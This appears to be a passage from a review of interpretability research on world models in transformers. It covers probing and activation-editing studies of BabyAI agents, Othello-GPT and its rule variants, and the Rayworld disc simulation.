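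The comparison with the floor is also somewhat unfair, because the rule copies the first layout cell by cell, whereas the probe has to recover all the cells from one vector. Even the vector that encodes the true current layout in the Complete-State model gives only 73.0 for object types, again below 82.2. So some of the shortfall comes from outside the transformer, either because the convolutional network drops details or because the probe can't extract them.

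Yun and colleagues argue that, even for the whole board, the Missing-State model does more than carry the first layout forward, because the score rises from 41.7 before the transformer to 64.4 at the action token. But if the agent counts as one of six types, locating it more accurately could alone account for about 12 of those 23 points. The instruction and actions also provide information about the target, since the instruction includes its type and color and the actions lead towards it. The transformer may also rearrange the encoded layout into a form the probe can read more easily. None of these explanations requires the model to update the position of any object.

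The neighborhood scores are better evidence because the cells around the agent change whenever it moves. Predicting them requires combining the agent's current location with the layout. For object types, the Missing-State model scores 75.2, compared with 47.8 for the untrained network and 39.8 for repeating the first state. The model therefore seems to connect the tracked location with remembered objects, though less reliably than the Complete-State model reads the result from its input. An MLP probe could do some of this combining itself, but the opposite trends across layers suggest it can't do all of it.

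The tables don't give separate scores for objects the agent has moved and those it has left alone, or for the target and objects irrelevant to the task. Separate scores would be most informative for MiniBossLevel, because a model that tracked changes to the level could match the current state better than the first layout does by getting moved keys and opened doors right.

### Training without instructions, or without any states

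Yun and colleagues also trained both models without instructions. Such models can't know which object the agent is heading for, but they can still learn how the bot tends to move. The probes then gave these results:

| GoToLocal, no instructions | Agent location | Board: type | Board: color | Neighborhood: type | Neighborhood: color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-State | 72.2 | 39.2 | 20.3 | 63.5 | 42.9 |
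| Missing-State | 88.1 | 44.3 | 21.4 | 62.0 | 40.9 |

Every score falls, and the scores for color on the whole board fall to the level of an untrained network. The researchers attribute this to color and type appearing only in the instructions. That can't be the full reason, because every state that the Complete-State model receives also contains the color of every object. A more likely cause is that without an instruction, color doesn't help predict the next action, since a red ball blocks the way just as a blue one does.

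The model received the colors of the whole board at every step of a million trajectories, yet the probe recovered them at the action token no better than it did from a network with random weights. Complete and frequent observation of this part of the state was not enough to make the model represent it at that token.

The Missing-State model again leads on location, now by 16 points, and by a smaller margin on the whole board. The two models score almost the same on the neighborhood. So in GoToLocal, the Missing-State model's lead on global information doesn't depend on the instructions, but most of the Complete-State model's advantage on the neighborhood does.

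Another experiment removed all the states. Since a model can't infer a random layout from actions alone, Yun and colleagues fixed one layout of GoToLocal and generated 10,000 trajectories from the agent's starting point to various targets. This matches the third training condition in the corridor, where the history determines the state but the input never shows it. One model received only the actions, and another also received the instructions.

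| GoToLocal, fixed layout | Agent location | Neighborhood: occupied or not | Neighborhood: type | Neighborhood: color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer with the first state | 12.1 | 50.0 | 32.8 | 16.7 |
| Actions only | 44.0 | 87.1 | 55.8 | 42.4 |
| Actions and instructions | 46.2 | 88.1 | 61.3 | 45.1 |

The location scores are well above the baseline but less than half the Missing-State model's 99.5%. These models had a hundredth of the trajectories and also no first state, so it is hard to say why they scored lower. Yun and colleagues conclude that instructions help most with types and colors, though the gain for color (2.7 points) is hardly larger than the gain for location (2.2).

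The neighborhood scores also mean less here than in the main experiment. Since the layout never changes, the probe can learn the map during its own training. It then needs only a rough location from the model to predict the nearby objects and their colors. That would explain how a probe can predict colors from a model whose input never mentioned any.

### Navigating without the states

Yun and colleagues tested whether the models could act on what they had learned by having them carry out new instructions, with a limit of 64 steps. GoToLocal had 108 test tasks. Of the 18 combinations of color and object, three had never appeared in training, and another 12 had never appeared in one quarter of the room. MiniBossLevel had 512 tasks with new layouts.

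In GoToLocal, the Missing-State model performed about as well as the Complete-State model. In MiniBossLevel, it succeeded less often than the Complete-State model, whose success rate was much lower than in GoToLocal. Both models far outperformed a random policy in both levels. Yun and colleagues take this as further evidence that the internal states matter for choosing actions.

The Missing-State model succeeded on unfamiliar layouts, which rules out the simplest form of memorization but doesn't show that the model updates a state at every step. Nothing in these environments happens at random after the start, so a model could plan the whole route from the first layout and then follow it by tracking only how many steps it had taken. A probe could still find the agent's location, because the plan and the step count determine it.

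Yun and colleagues did not test the model by forcing an occasional wrong move, which would distinguish the two possibilities much as random detours did for the taxi models. After an unplanned left turn, a model with only a fixed route would make its remaining moves unchanged and miss its target. A model that updated the agent's location and direction, or recalculated them from all the actions, could correct its course.

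### Other differences between the two models

The missing states were not the only difference in training. Yun and colleagues chose the settings for each model by its performance on validation data, which led to different schedules:

| | Complete-State | Missing-State |
|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal: passes through the data | 50 | 100 |
| GoToLocal: learning rate | 0.00003 | 0.00001 |
| MiniBossLevel: passes through the data | 50 | 150 |
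| MiniBossLevel: learning rate | 0.00003 | 0.0001 |

In GoToLocal, the model with the fuller map trained for twice as long, at a third of the learning rate. Longer training alone doesn't ensure a fuller map, because in MiniBossLevel the Missing-State model trained for three times as long and still had the less complete map. But the training schedule could explain some of the eight-point difference in object types, as could the final states that the Missing-State model received in half of its training. The navigation results average three training runs per model, but the probing tables don't show the variation between runs, so it is also unclear how well the smaller differences would replicate.

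All the probing results come from MLP probes, with no linear probe or control task to show how much of the state the probe itself computes. The untrained networks partly address this problem, since the same probe extracts little from them.

A larger gap is that the study never changes the state inside a model to see whether the next action changes with it. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) shows how such a test could work in models that solve a cube puzzle. It uses linear probes to replace the cube state inside a model with another state that is equally far from the solution but shares no good next move with the first. It then checks whether the model's next move suits the new state. This happened more often in models that had explicitly learned to predict cube states, and the states inside those models were also easier to decode.

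The equivalent test in BabyAI would be to edit the Missing-State model's representation of the agent's position, moving it from one side of the target to the other, and see whether the agent turned around. In the Complete-State model, later layers might undo the edit by looking up the true location again, as in the corridor's conflict test. Decoding can't replace this test, since Brodjian and colleagues found states that they could decode well with probes but not edit.

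### Later work on the comparison

No one appears to have published a replication of the BabyAI comparison, with or without matched training schedules. The most relevant later criticism comes from Li, Cao and Cheung (2024). In *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, they argue that studies which probe for a complete list of state variables, including studies of embodied sequences, can't show whether a model maintains a general picture of the world or only the variables its task requires.

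Several levels of abstraction, borrowed from reinforcement learning, differ in how much of the world's state they keep. The most detailed keeps everything needed to predict how the world will change and what rewards will follow. A coarser one keeps only the long-term value of each action, and the coarsest keeps only the best next action. Two BabyAI layouts that differ only in the color of a distant, irrelevant box are different at the first level but identical at the other two.

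Agent location belongs to more than one of these levels, because an agent without the current state needs its location to predict the next layout and to choose a move. We therefore can't tell from the Missing-State model's 99.5% which kind of representation it has. The whole-board scores could in principle show this, but they don't separate the target from the other objects.

Li, Cao and Cheung designed a text task that separates the levels. A language model reads where objects start in a row of containers, where they should end up and which operations an agent has already carried out. It then has to list the remaining operations. Like the Missing-State model, it receives a starting state and a series of changes. Fine-tuning raised the share of problems solved from about 3% to 88% for Llama 2 13B and from about 2% to 92% for Mistral 7B.

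The fine-tuned models mainly retained what they needed to finish the task, such as which object to handle next and its direction. Probes recovered less of the general state, including the positions of all the objects. The models had to infer the current state from its history, and they did this well enough to solve most problems without keeping a full representation of it.

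## Othello, where the board is never shown

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that learns to continue games of Othello from lists of moves. It never receives a board, and the discs on the board keep changing color. The BabyAI models, by contrast, received at least one layout of their grid, and most objects in it stayed put. Researchers have also edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, which no one did with the grid in the BabyAI models.

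Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Four discs fill the center at the start, and black moves first. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's color. All the trapped discs then flip to the player's color. A player who can't trap anything misses a turn, and the game ends when neither player can move.

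Each input token gives the square where a disc is placed, but not the disc's color or which discs it flips. The moves still determine the board, because every game starts from the same four discs and the rules are deterministic. This is the third training condition from the corridor, in which the input never shows the state but the history determines it.

Part of the board is easy to read from the list. A square outside the center holds a disc if its name has already appeared, and a linear probe could work that out from the raw moves. Colors are harder. A disc can flip many times, and each flip depends on the other discs at that moment. (Without flipping, the order of the moves would usually give the colors away.)

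### Decoding and editing the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the original Othello-GPT, which has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. They trained one version on four fifths of a collection of about 140,000 championship games, and another on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves.

On new games, the synthetic model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained one. To test for memorization, the researchers trained a model without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on games that opened with C5 was still 0.02%. The model can't have memorized those games, although other openings can lead to some of the same boards.

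The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates across the layers:

| Network | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. A probe that correctly identified the occupied squares but assigned their colors at random would be wrong 23 to 24% of the time, and the linear probes did little better than that. The MLP probe recovered almost the whole board from the synthetic model but not from the untrained one, so it wasn't simply calculating the colors from a scrambled list of moves.

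The championship model's weaker board representation is consistent with its failure on Vafa and colleagues' compression test. But it was also trained on less than a hundredth as many games as the model it is compared with, so the players' strategy may not fully explain the difference.

To test whether the model used the board encoded in its activations, Li and colleagues edited that board one square at a time. They adjusted the activations at the newest token until the MLP probe classified the square as the color they wanted, and repeated this at every layer from the fourth onward. If the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the model's top eight predictions and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them.

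The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The training data contained no such positions, but the model's predictions still followed the rules for the edited board.

Repeating the edit mattered because a later layer could undo it. In one example, the researchers changed a disc at one layer and the next layer changed it back. The correction must have drawn on information that the edit left intact, either elsewhere in the same vector or at earlier tokens. This resembles the corridor's conflict test, in which a model can undo a change by reading its input again.

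### Why "mine" and "theirs" work better

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network mainly represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. This is a simpler explanation for the linear probes' high error rates, which had suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form.

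The table shows the difference by following the square D5 through five legal moves. At the start of these games, D4 and E5 are black, and D5 and E4 are white. "Mine" means that the disc belongs to the player who moves next.

| Move | What happens to D5 | Color of D5 | Next player | Label of D5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | white | black | theirs |
| Black C5 | flips | black | white | theirs |
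| White C6 | flips | white | black | theirs |
| Black D6 | flips | black | white | theirs |
| White E6 | stays | black | black | mine |
| Black F5 | stays | black | white | theirs |

D5 changes color on each of the first three moves, but its label stays the same. On the last two moves, its label changes although its color doesn't. The model has to produce these labels from the input "C5, C6, D6, E6, F5", which doesn't include D5.

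The relative labels suit the task because they make the rules the same for both players. A move is legal if the square is empty and, in some direction, the discs next to it are one or more "theirs" followed by a "mine". Black can play F5 at the end because E5, to its left, is "theirs" and D5, beyond it, is "mine".

They also explain why the linear probes failed. Let $r$ be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "theirs", and let $p$ be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. The disc's color, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

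$$c = r \times p.$$

A linear probe can't multiply $r$ by $p$ even if the activations contain both, but an MLP probe can.

With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes that reached 99.6% accuracy in decoding the board. Their untrained baseline of 34 to 37% is a poor comparison, because always answering "empty" would score higher. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, confirmed the effect of the labels in their own eight-layer model. The table compares their linear probes with the MLP probes that Li and colleagues trained on the original synthetic model.

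| After layer | Linear, black/white | MLP, black/white | Linear, mine/theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 88.7% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 92.5% | 94.8% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 95.4% | 99.5% |

Editing became simpler too. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for the new label to the residual stream at every layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, p_{\text{mine}}.$$

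Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73. These results are strong evidence that later calculations use the directions the probes found.

### How the network computes the board

The model first computes which squares are occupied, the easiest part of reconstructing the board. Attention in the first layer copies the names of the played squares to the newest token. A linear probe distinguishes empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before this step and 98.9% after it. Some attention heads attend only to every other move, which separates the current player's moves from the opponent's.

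These heads could roughly estimate the colors by assigning every disc to the player who placed it and ignoring flips. That may explain much of the 90.8% accuracy after one layer. Later layers would then have to correct the colors of discs that have flipped.

Nanda and colleagues also found a linear feature for the discs that flip on the current move. When they subtracted it for one of those discs, the model's predictions moved toward the board on which that disc had not flipped, and errors measured against that board fell from 1.69 to 0.49. An eight-layer transformer can't use this feature to update the board up to 60 times in a row, but it could store each move's flips at that move's token and combine them at later tokens.

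This doesn't fully solve the problem, because which discs a move flips depends on which discs flipped earlier. The network may therefore rely on approximations. Researchers who traced its calculations in 2024 found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. Their best guess was that the model has learned a collection of such shortcuts, though they couldn't rule out that it also uses a general algorithm.

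Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, summarize other evidence for local rules. One early neuron responds to a particular trapping move and flips the opponent's discs in the model's internal board. Neurons that implement the trapping condition are most common in layers 5 and 6. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, looked for broader patterns with sparse autoencoders, which express each activation vector as a combination of a few learned features. They found features for edges and corners in the first layer, and features for the center, which changes often, in later layers. Features that seemed to mark discs that could no longer be flipped appeared mostly in layers 2 to 4, but these features varied between training runs of the autoencoder.

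The model doesn't always need the complete board. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Few squares are empty by then, and a larger share of them are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the model's internal board late in the game still worked, leaving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. The model therefore seems to use the board alongside any simpler rules.

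Cao and colleagues tested directly whether the model's representation of the board updates when discs are flipped. They chose 1,000 positions in which one legal move flipped exactly one disc and another legal move left that disc alone. Their probe's log-odds for who owned the disc differed by about 14 between the two moves, a factor of more than a million in the odds. A model that remembered only who had placed each disc would not show this difference.

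Their linear probe classified squares with an accuracy of 0.994 at layer 5 (the sixth layer, counting from 0). If errors were independent, about a third of the 64-square boards would have at least one misclassified square.

They also replaced moves in legal games with illegal ones and trained a linear probe to detect the violation. The probe was right 89% of the time on a balanced set of legal and illegal moves. A probe that also had to identify which rule was broken was right 78% of the time. The violations were placing a disc on an occupied square, failing to trap any discs, and making a move that only the opponent could make.

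A method that used no labels measured how far the activations moved from one token to the next. It ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time, or about 75% with the best sparse autoencoder, where chance is 50%.

The model breaks the rules more often than its top predictions indicate. When Cao and colleagues sampled 1,000 complete games from its probabilities, 885 were legal throughout. A small chance of error at each move adds up over a long game, and sampling sometimes picks moves to which the model assigns low probability.

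### Boards that researchers can decode but not edit

Hazineh and colleagues changed the model's representation of the board in one layer at a time to find out where the model uses it, whereas Nanda and colleagues had changed it in all layers. They took two possible continuations of a game, ran the model on one, and edited its activations to represent the board from the other. They then compared the model's scores for all next moves with the scores it gave when run on the other continuation.

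The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no visible effect, even though the probes there were near their peak accuracy of 99.5%. The researchers suggest that the network finishes computing the board in its middle layers and uses it there to choose moves, which would leave the later copy of the board unused.

A small transformer with one layer and one attention head made legal predictions about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could still decode much of the board from it. Editing the model's representation of the board did not change its predictions as expected. In a model with four layers and one head per layer, the edits worked much as they did in the full-size model.

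The design of the network makes these failures less surprising. After a model's last layer (the only layer in a one-layer model), the output is essentially a weighted sum of the activations. No later layer can combine "this disc is mine" with "that disc is theirs" to find a legal move, though an earlier calculation might have used the same information.

The failure at the second-to-last layer is more informative, because one layer still follows it. It supports the view that the choice of moves is already well advanced by that layer, and shows why a probe's best layer isn't necessarily the best place to edit.

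### Other models and other rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello. With the full synthetic dataset, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2,000 games, error rates ranged from 34% to 77%. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the results worse.

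When the models had to produce two moves in a row, they made errors 3 to 6% of the time even with the full dataset. This is hard to reconcile with the single-move result, because a legal first move should lead to a position like those in training.

Yuan and Søgaard learned a mapping between the activations of two models and measured how similar the activations became, rather than training probes to find the board. Similarity was often above 80% and reached 97%. They take this as stronger evidence than probing provides that the models learned the board.

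That conclusion seems too strong. The models in this comparison were trained on only 20,000 games, and the ones trained on synthetic games still made illegal predictions more than a quarter of the time. Two models could also have similar activations because both represent the number of moves played or the squares already taken, so the high similarity doesn't show that they represent the colors of the discs.

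In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) made the rules uncertain instead, by training transformers on mixtures of two games without labelling which game each sequence came from. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the outermost two discs of a trapped line. Its boards match those of ordinary Othello until a move traps three or more discs in a line. After that, the same moves can produce two different boards, depending on the rules, so the state may stay uncertain even given the whole history.

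The model used nearly the same directions for both boards. Probes trained on one game could be used to edit the other game's board almost as well as probes trained on that other game. The two representations differed most at the squares where the games were most likely to differ ($R^2 = 0.95$ at the last layer).

The model also estimated which game it was in. Probes for the game did no better in layers 1 to 4 than a probe on the raw moves, but they were about 90% accurate from layer 5 onward. Chawla and colleagues traced the estimate to a small circuit in layers 4 and 5 and steered the estimate on sequences that were legal in both games. Before steering, moves legal only in ordinary Othello had 48% of the total probability on next moves legal in just one game. Steering could raise that share to 68% or lower it to 1%.

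In another variant, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear instead of flipping, and a player may move next to any disc of their own color. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 should still be legal in ordinary Othello at move 10. On longer sequences that were legal in both games, the layer-5 probe for the ordinary board was about 99% accurate, but the probe for the DelFlank board was only about 67%.

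The model had therefore largely dropped a board that was possible but almost never useful in training. Steering it toward DelFlank at layer 2 raised the accuracy of the DelFlank probe to 77%. Under partial observation, whether a model represents a state depends on how often that state matters, as well as on whether the history allows it.

### Training without signals from later moves

Even in ordinary Othello, most predictions don't depend on every disc. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) asked why the model still represents the discs a prediction doesn't depend on. They call a disc useful if flipping it would change the set of legal next moves, and useless otherwise.

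The explanation lies in how errors adjust the weights. For the activations at a particular layer and token, the researchers divide the training signal into three parts:

$$\nabla L = \nabla L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla L_{\text{shared}}.$$

The direct part comes from the prediction made at that token. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions, which depend on these activations through attention. The shared part comes through paths that bypass these activations, and matters because the network uses the same weights at every token. A disc that is useless now may be useful ten moves later, and training the weights to find it then will also tend to make them find it now.

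Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer Othello model and fitted linear probes to it. They then repeated the training run exactly and measured how much each part of the signal moved the activations toward the final representation of the board. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, and positive numbers mean that the signal helped.

| Training signal | Useful discs | Useless discs |
|---|---|---|
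| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The immediate prediction helped the model learn useful discs but had no clear effect on useless ones, which the model learned from the other two signals. The probes were also more accurate for useful discs than for useless ones in every layer, and the gap widened with depth. This fits Vafa and colleagues' finding that networks have trouble distinguishing states with the same legal next moves, such as the middle cells of the corridor.

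The pre-cached signal bears most directly on whether a model stores its state, because it can arise only if later tokens read activations from earlier ones. Its positive effect on useless discs suggests that the model computes some board information at one move and uses it at a later one, instead of always recomputing the board from the list of moves.

Myopic training removes this signal. The model can still attend to earlier tokens, but training doesn't adjust the activations at those tokens to reduce errors in later predictions. Probes recovered much less of the board from a myopic Othello model than from an ordinary one.

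An important weakness of this comparison is that the researchers trained only one model of each kind. The myopic model also trained less stably and never learned to predict legal moves as well. Its poorer representation of the board may have contributed to its poorer predictions, or both may result from the difficulty of learning calculations that span several layers without signals from later tokens.

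## Simplified Othello and half-seen moving discs

Othello-GPT has an internal board that researchers can edit, but they can't tell from studying a single game which of the game's features led the model to form it. To find out, Brodjian and colleagues trained the same eight-layer transformer, with about 25 million parameters, on four versions of Othello. They also trained it on Rayworld, a simulated world of moving discs whose inputs show much more of the state than a list of moves does.

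Probes could decode the state in every version. Editing the state along the probes' directions worked well in standard Othello but mostly failed in the other versions.

### Four versions of Othello

The trapping rule makes the legal moves depend on the discs' colors, and flipping makes those colors hard to recover from the list of moves. Three of the four versions change one of these rules or both:

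| Version | Where a player may place a disc | Discs flipped per move |
|---|---|---|
| standard | where it traps opposing discs | 2.2 |
| adjacent-flip | next to a disc of the player's own color, including diagonally | 0.27 |
| adjacent-noflip | next to a disc of the player's own color, including diagonally | 0 |
| standard-noflip | where it traps opposing discs | 0 |

In adjacent-noflip, every disc keeps the color of the player who placed it. Players rarely miss a turn in the first 20 moves, so during those moves one player's discs are every other move in the list, plus two of the starting discs. A transformer could find the legal moves by attending to the current player's moves and marking the empty squares around them, without reconstructing the board.

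In standard-noflip, a disc's color depends only on its square, so every game fills in the same checkerboard in a different order. The four starting discs form a small checkerboard. Along a row or column, a new disc can trap only one opposing disc, so it lands two squares from another disc of its own color and continues the pattern. Along a diagonal, all the discs have the same color, so there is nothing to trap.

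### Rayworld

In Rayworld, an observer looks into a flat, trapezoidal area in which two discs move in straight lines at constant speed for 40 frames. The observer sends out a fan of 128 rays. Each ray returns the brightness of the first disc it hits (0.4 for one disc and 0.8 for the other) or 0 if it hits neither. A frame is therefore a row of 128 numbers, and the model learns to predict the next frame.

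The state consists of eight numbers, the two coordinates and two velocity components of each disc. A frame shows a disc's direction but not its distance, which the model has to infer from how many rays the disc covers and which disc hides the other. The model needs more than one frame to infer velocity. The observations are therefore partial, but the newest frame shows most of the relevant information.

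In the "blink" version, each disc has a 5% chance per frame, starting after the third frame, of vanishing for 1 to 12 frames. While a disc is hidden, the model has to work out its position from earlier frames. A ray at the edge signals the frame before a disc vanishes and the last frame in which it is hidden. Other versions make the observations coarser by using larger discs and as few as five rays.

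### Scoring a probe and an edit

Probe Skill compares a probe's error on new data with the error of a trivial guess that ignores the model:

$$\text{Probe Skill} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{probe}}}{L_{\text{trivial}}}.$$

In Othello, the trivial guess for a square is whatever that square most often contains. If that guess were wrong 40% of the time and the probe 1% of the time, Probe Skill would be 1 − 0.01/0.40 = 0.975. For the coordinates and velocities in Rayworld, Probe Skill equals $R^2$.

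To test an edit, the researchers change the simulator's state after 20 steps by flipping one disc's color in Othello or moving one disc in Rayworld. The simulator then gives the correct next observation for both the original and the edited world. The researchers write the edited state into the model and measure how far its prediction is from each observation.

The Edit Index counts only the part of the output that the edit should change, meaning the rays that differ between the two worlds or the squares whose legality differs. If $A$ is the prediction's root-mean-square distance from the original world's observation and $B$ its distance from the edited one, then

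$$\text{Edit Index} = \frac{A - B}{A + B}.$$

An index of −1 means the prediction matches the original world, and +1 means it matches the edited one. If the prediction is 0.4 from the original and 0.1 from the edited observation, the index is (0.4 − 0.1)/(0.4 + 0.1) = +0.6.

Edit Fidelity covers the whole output, so it also reveals damage elsewhere:

$$\text{Edit Fidelity} = 1 - \frac{\text{error after the edit}}{\text{error without the edit}},$$

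where both errors are distances from the edited world's observation. An edit that reduces the error from 0.30 to 0.10 scores 1 − 0.10/0.30 = 0.67. A score of 0 means no improvement, and a negative score means the edit made the prediction worse.

If the Edit Index and Edit Fidelity are both near zero, the edit has moved the prediction away from the original world but no closer to the edited one. Without an edit, the models have an Edit Index between −0.89 and −0.98, so a rise to −0.10 can look like considerable progress on its own.

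### Three ways to write a state into the model

All three editing methods change the activations only at the newest token. Pseudoinverse injection applies the linear-probe steering described earlier once, at one layer, and multiplies the change by an adjustable strength. At a strength of 1, the probe's new prediction is exactly the target.

Gradient steering is the stepwise version for an MLP probe. It takes 100 steps and repeats the process at every later layer.

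The inverse map doesn't use a probe. It is a small network $g$ that predicts activations from the state, the reverse of what a probe does. The researchers train it on the same ordinary pairs of states and activations as the probes, then replace the model's entire vector at one layer with the map's output:

$$z^* = g(s^*),$$

where $s^*$ is the target state and $z^*$ the new activation vector.

For each method, Brodjian and colleagues tried different layers and, where relevant, step sizes. They report the setting with the highest Edit Index among those that did not worsen the overall prediction. Each score is an average over 1,000 edits.

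### What the probes could decode

These are the MLP probes' scores for the main versions:

| Version | Raw inputs | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard | 0.809 | 0.583 | 0.976 |
| Othello, adjacent-flip | 0.914 | 0.700 | 0.970 |
| Othello, adjacent-noflip | 0.983 | 0.588 | 0.990 |
| Othello, standard-noflip | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.885 | 0.945 | 0.973 |
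| Rayworld, blink | 0.809 | 0.870 | 0.979 |
| Rayworld, 8 rays | 0.877 | 0.919 | 0.932 |

Probes score high on all the trained models, but the scores mean very different things when compared with the baselines. In standard Othello, a probe recovers much more of the board from the trained model than from the moves. In adjacent-noflip this advantage disappears, and linear probes score 0.988 on both the moves and the trained model. The untrained network does poorly in this version, so a random-weights baseline alone would have wrongly suggested that the trained model had computed something that wasn't already plain in the input.

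In Rayworld the untrained network is the stronger baseline. Its score is within 0.03 of the trained model's in every main version except blink, where the gap is 0.11. A hidden disc is missing from the newest frame, so this gap suggests that training taught the model to track it. But each disc is hidden for only about a fifth of the frames, and there is no separate score for those frames.

### What the edits changed

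The next table gives the Edit Index for each method, with Edit Fidelity in brackets. The Rayworld edits use the discs' exact coordinates.

| Version | Inverse map | Gradient steering | Pseudoinverse injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard | +0.81 (0.62) | +0.83 (0.72) | +0.82 (0.70) |
| Othello, adjacent-flip | +0.66 (0.49) | −0.06 (0.21) | +0.35 (0.17) |
| Othello, adjacent-noflip | −0.03 (0.26) | −0.96 (−0.01) | −0.23 (0.19) |
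| Othello, standard-noflip | −0.93 (−0.01) | −0.97 (−0.01) | −0.95 (0.00) |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | +0.59 (0.66) | −0.16 (0.04) | −0.10 (0.04) |
| Rayworld, blink | +0.51 (0.55) | −0.09 (0.02) | +0.02 (0.01) |
| Rayworld, 8 rays | +0.71 (0.73) | −0.07 (0.12) | +0.21 (0.00) |

Poor prediction can't explain the failures, because every model closed at least 99% of the gap in loss between a trivial guess and the best possible prediction.

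### Simpler rules, less editable boards

All three methods worked in standard Othello, and about equally well on boards that no legal game could produce. Adjacent-flip was harder to steer, even though its legal moves still depend on colors and its discs still flip. The inverse map worked there, so the model's later layers can use a board written into them. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that the model represents this board in a form the probes miss. The map may also have learned part of the simple adjacency rule and written information about legal moves along with the board.

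The adjacency rule alone probably doesn't prevent steering, because Chawla and colleagues could edit the board with linear probes in DelFlank, which has a similar placement rule. However, DelFlank's disappearing discs make its board harder to infer from the moves. The researchers also edited all eight layers at once, whereas pseudoinverse injection changes only one.

None of the methods worked in the main test on adjacent-noflip, which recolored a single disc. Without flipping, the number of moves fixes how many discs each player has, so no legal game can lead to a board changed in this way. When the researchers instead recolored one disc of each color and kept to boards that a game could reach, the inverse map scored +0.88, pseudoinverse injection −0.04, and gradient steering −0.94.

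An inverse map trained only on activations from step 20 could also recolor a single disc, with a score of +0.86. It worked at nearby even steps but failed at every odd step, when the other player was about to move. Editing the activations can therefore change the colors, but one map does not work throughout the game.

Another test suggests that the model partly looks up a disc's color at the move that placed it. The original inverse map scored −0.03 when it wrote only at the newest token. Writing only at the token for the move that placed the disc didn't work either, but writing at both tokens raised the score to +0.40.

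In standard-noflip, the model needs to track only which squares are taken and whose turn it is. Changing a disc's color has no effect on the model's predictions, although a probe decodes every color perfectly. This fits the finding by Vafa and colleagues that Othello models tend to group boards by their legal next moves, which carry less information than the full board.

The four versions don't completely separate the effects of the two rules. None of them keeps the flipping rule while making color irrelevant to legal moves, so they can't show whether a model would form an editable board representation just because the board is hard to infer.

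### Where the Othello model assembles its board

In standard Othello, the inverse map improved the overall prediction only when it wrote after layer 4 or 5. Brodjian and colleagues also had the map write the unedited board, which should have left the prediction unchanged but did so only at those two layers.

They then stopped the later layers from attending to earlier moves. Blocking this attention from layer 7 onward increased the prediction loss by only 0.013 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with a normal loss of 2.03. Blocking it from layer 6 added 0.076 nats, and blocking it from layer 5 or earlier added at least 0.258.

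By about layer 5, then, the model has gathered most of what it needs at the newest token. A board written at an earlier layer gets mixed with information the model is still collecting from the moves, and one written at a later layer lacks details the model has since added for its prediction. This is consistent with Hazineh and colleagues' successful edits in the middle layers. These tests don't show whether the model carries its board forward or assembles it afresh at each move.

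### What the inverse map writes in Rayworld

In Rayworld, no layer plays a similar role. The table gives the Edit Index when the researchers write at different depths. The last column shows the result when they run the model on the edited world's full history and copy the resulting activations at the newest token into the original run.

| Layers completed | Othello, inverse map | Rayworld, inverse map | Rayworld, copied activations |
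|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| 1 | −0.20 | +0.06 | +0.41 |
| 3 | +0.26 | +0.44 | +0.77 |
| 5 | +0.81 | +0.57 | +0.89 |
| 8 | +0.16 | +0.55 | +0.91 |

To see what the Rayworld model computes, Brodjian and colleagues passed its intermediate activations directly to the output layer. A rough version of the next frame appeared after layer 3, and most of the final frame after layer 5. The inverse map begins to work well at about the same depth, so it probably writes a partly rendered next frame rather than the discs' coordinates.

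The results after layer 8 support this explanation. Only the output layer remains at that point, so the inverse map must have learned to do most of the conversion from positions to a picture. A separate network of the same size, trained to draw frames directly from the state, scored +0.61 on its own, about the same as the inverse map. The map's success therefore shows that the model can be controlled through a list of positions, but not that it stores such a list.

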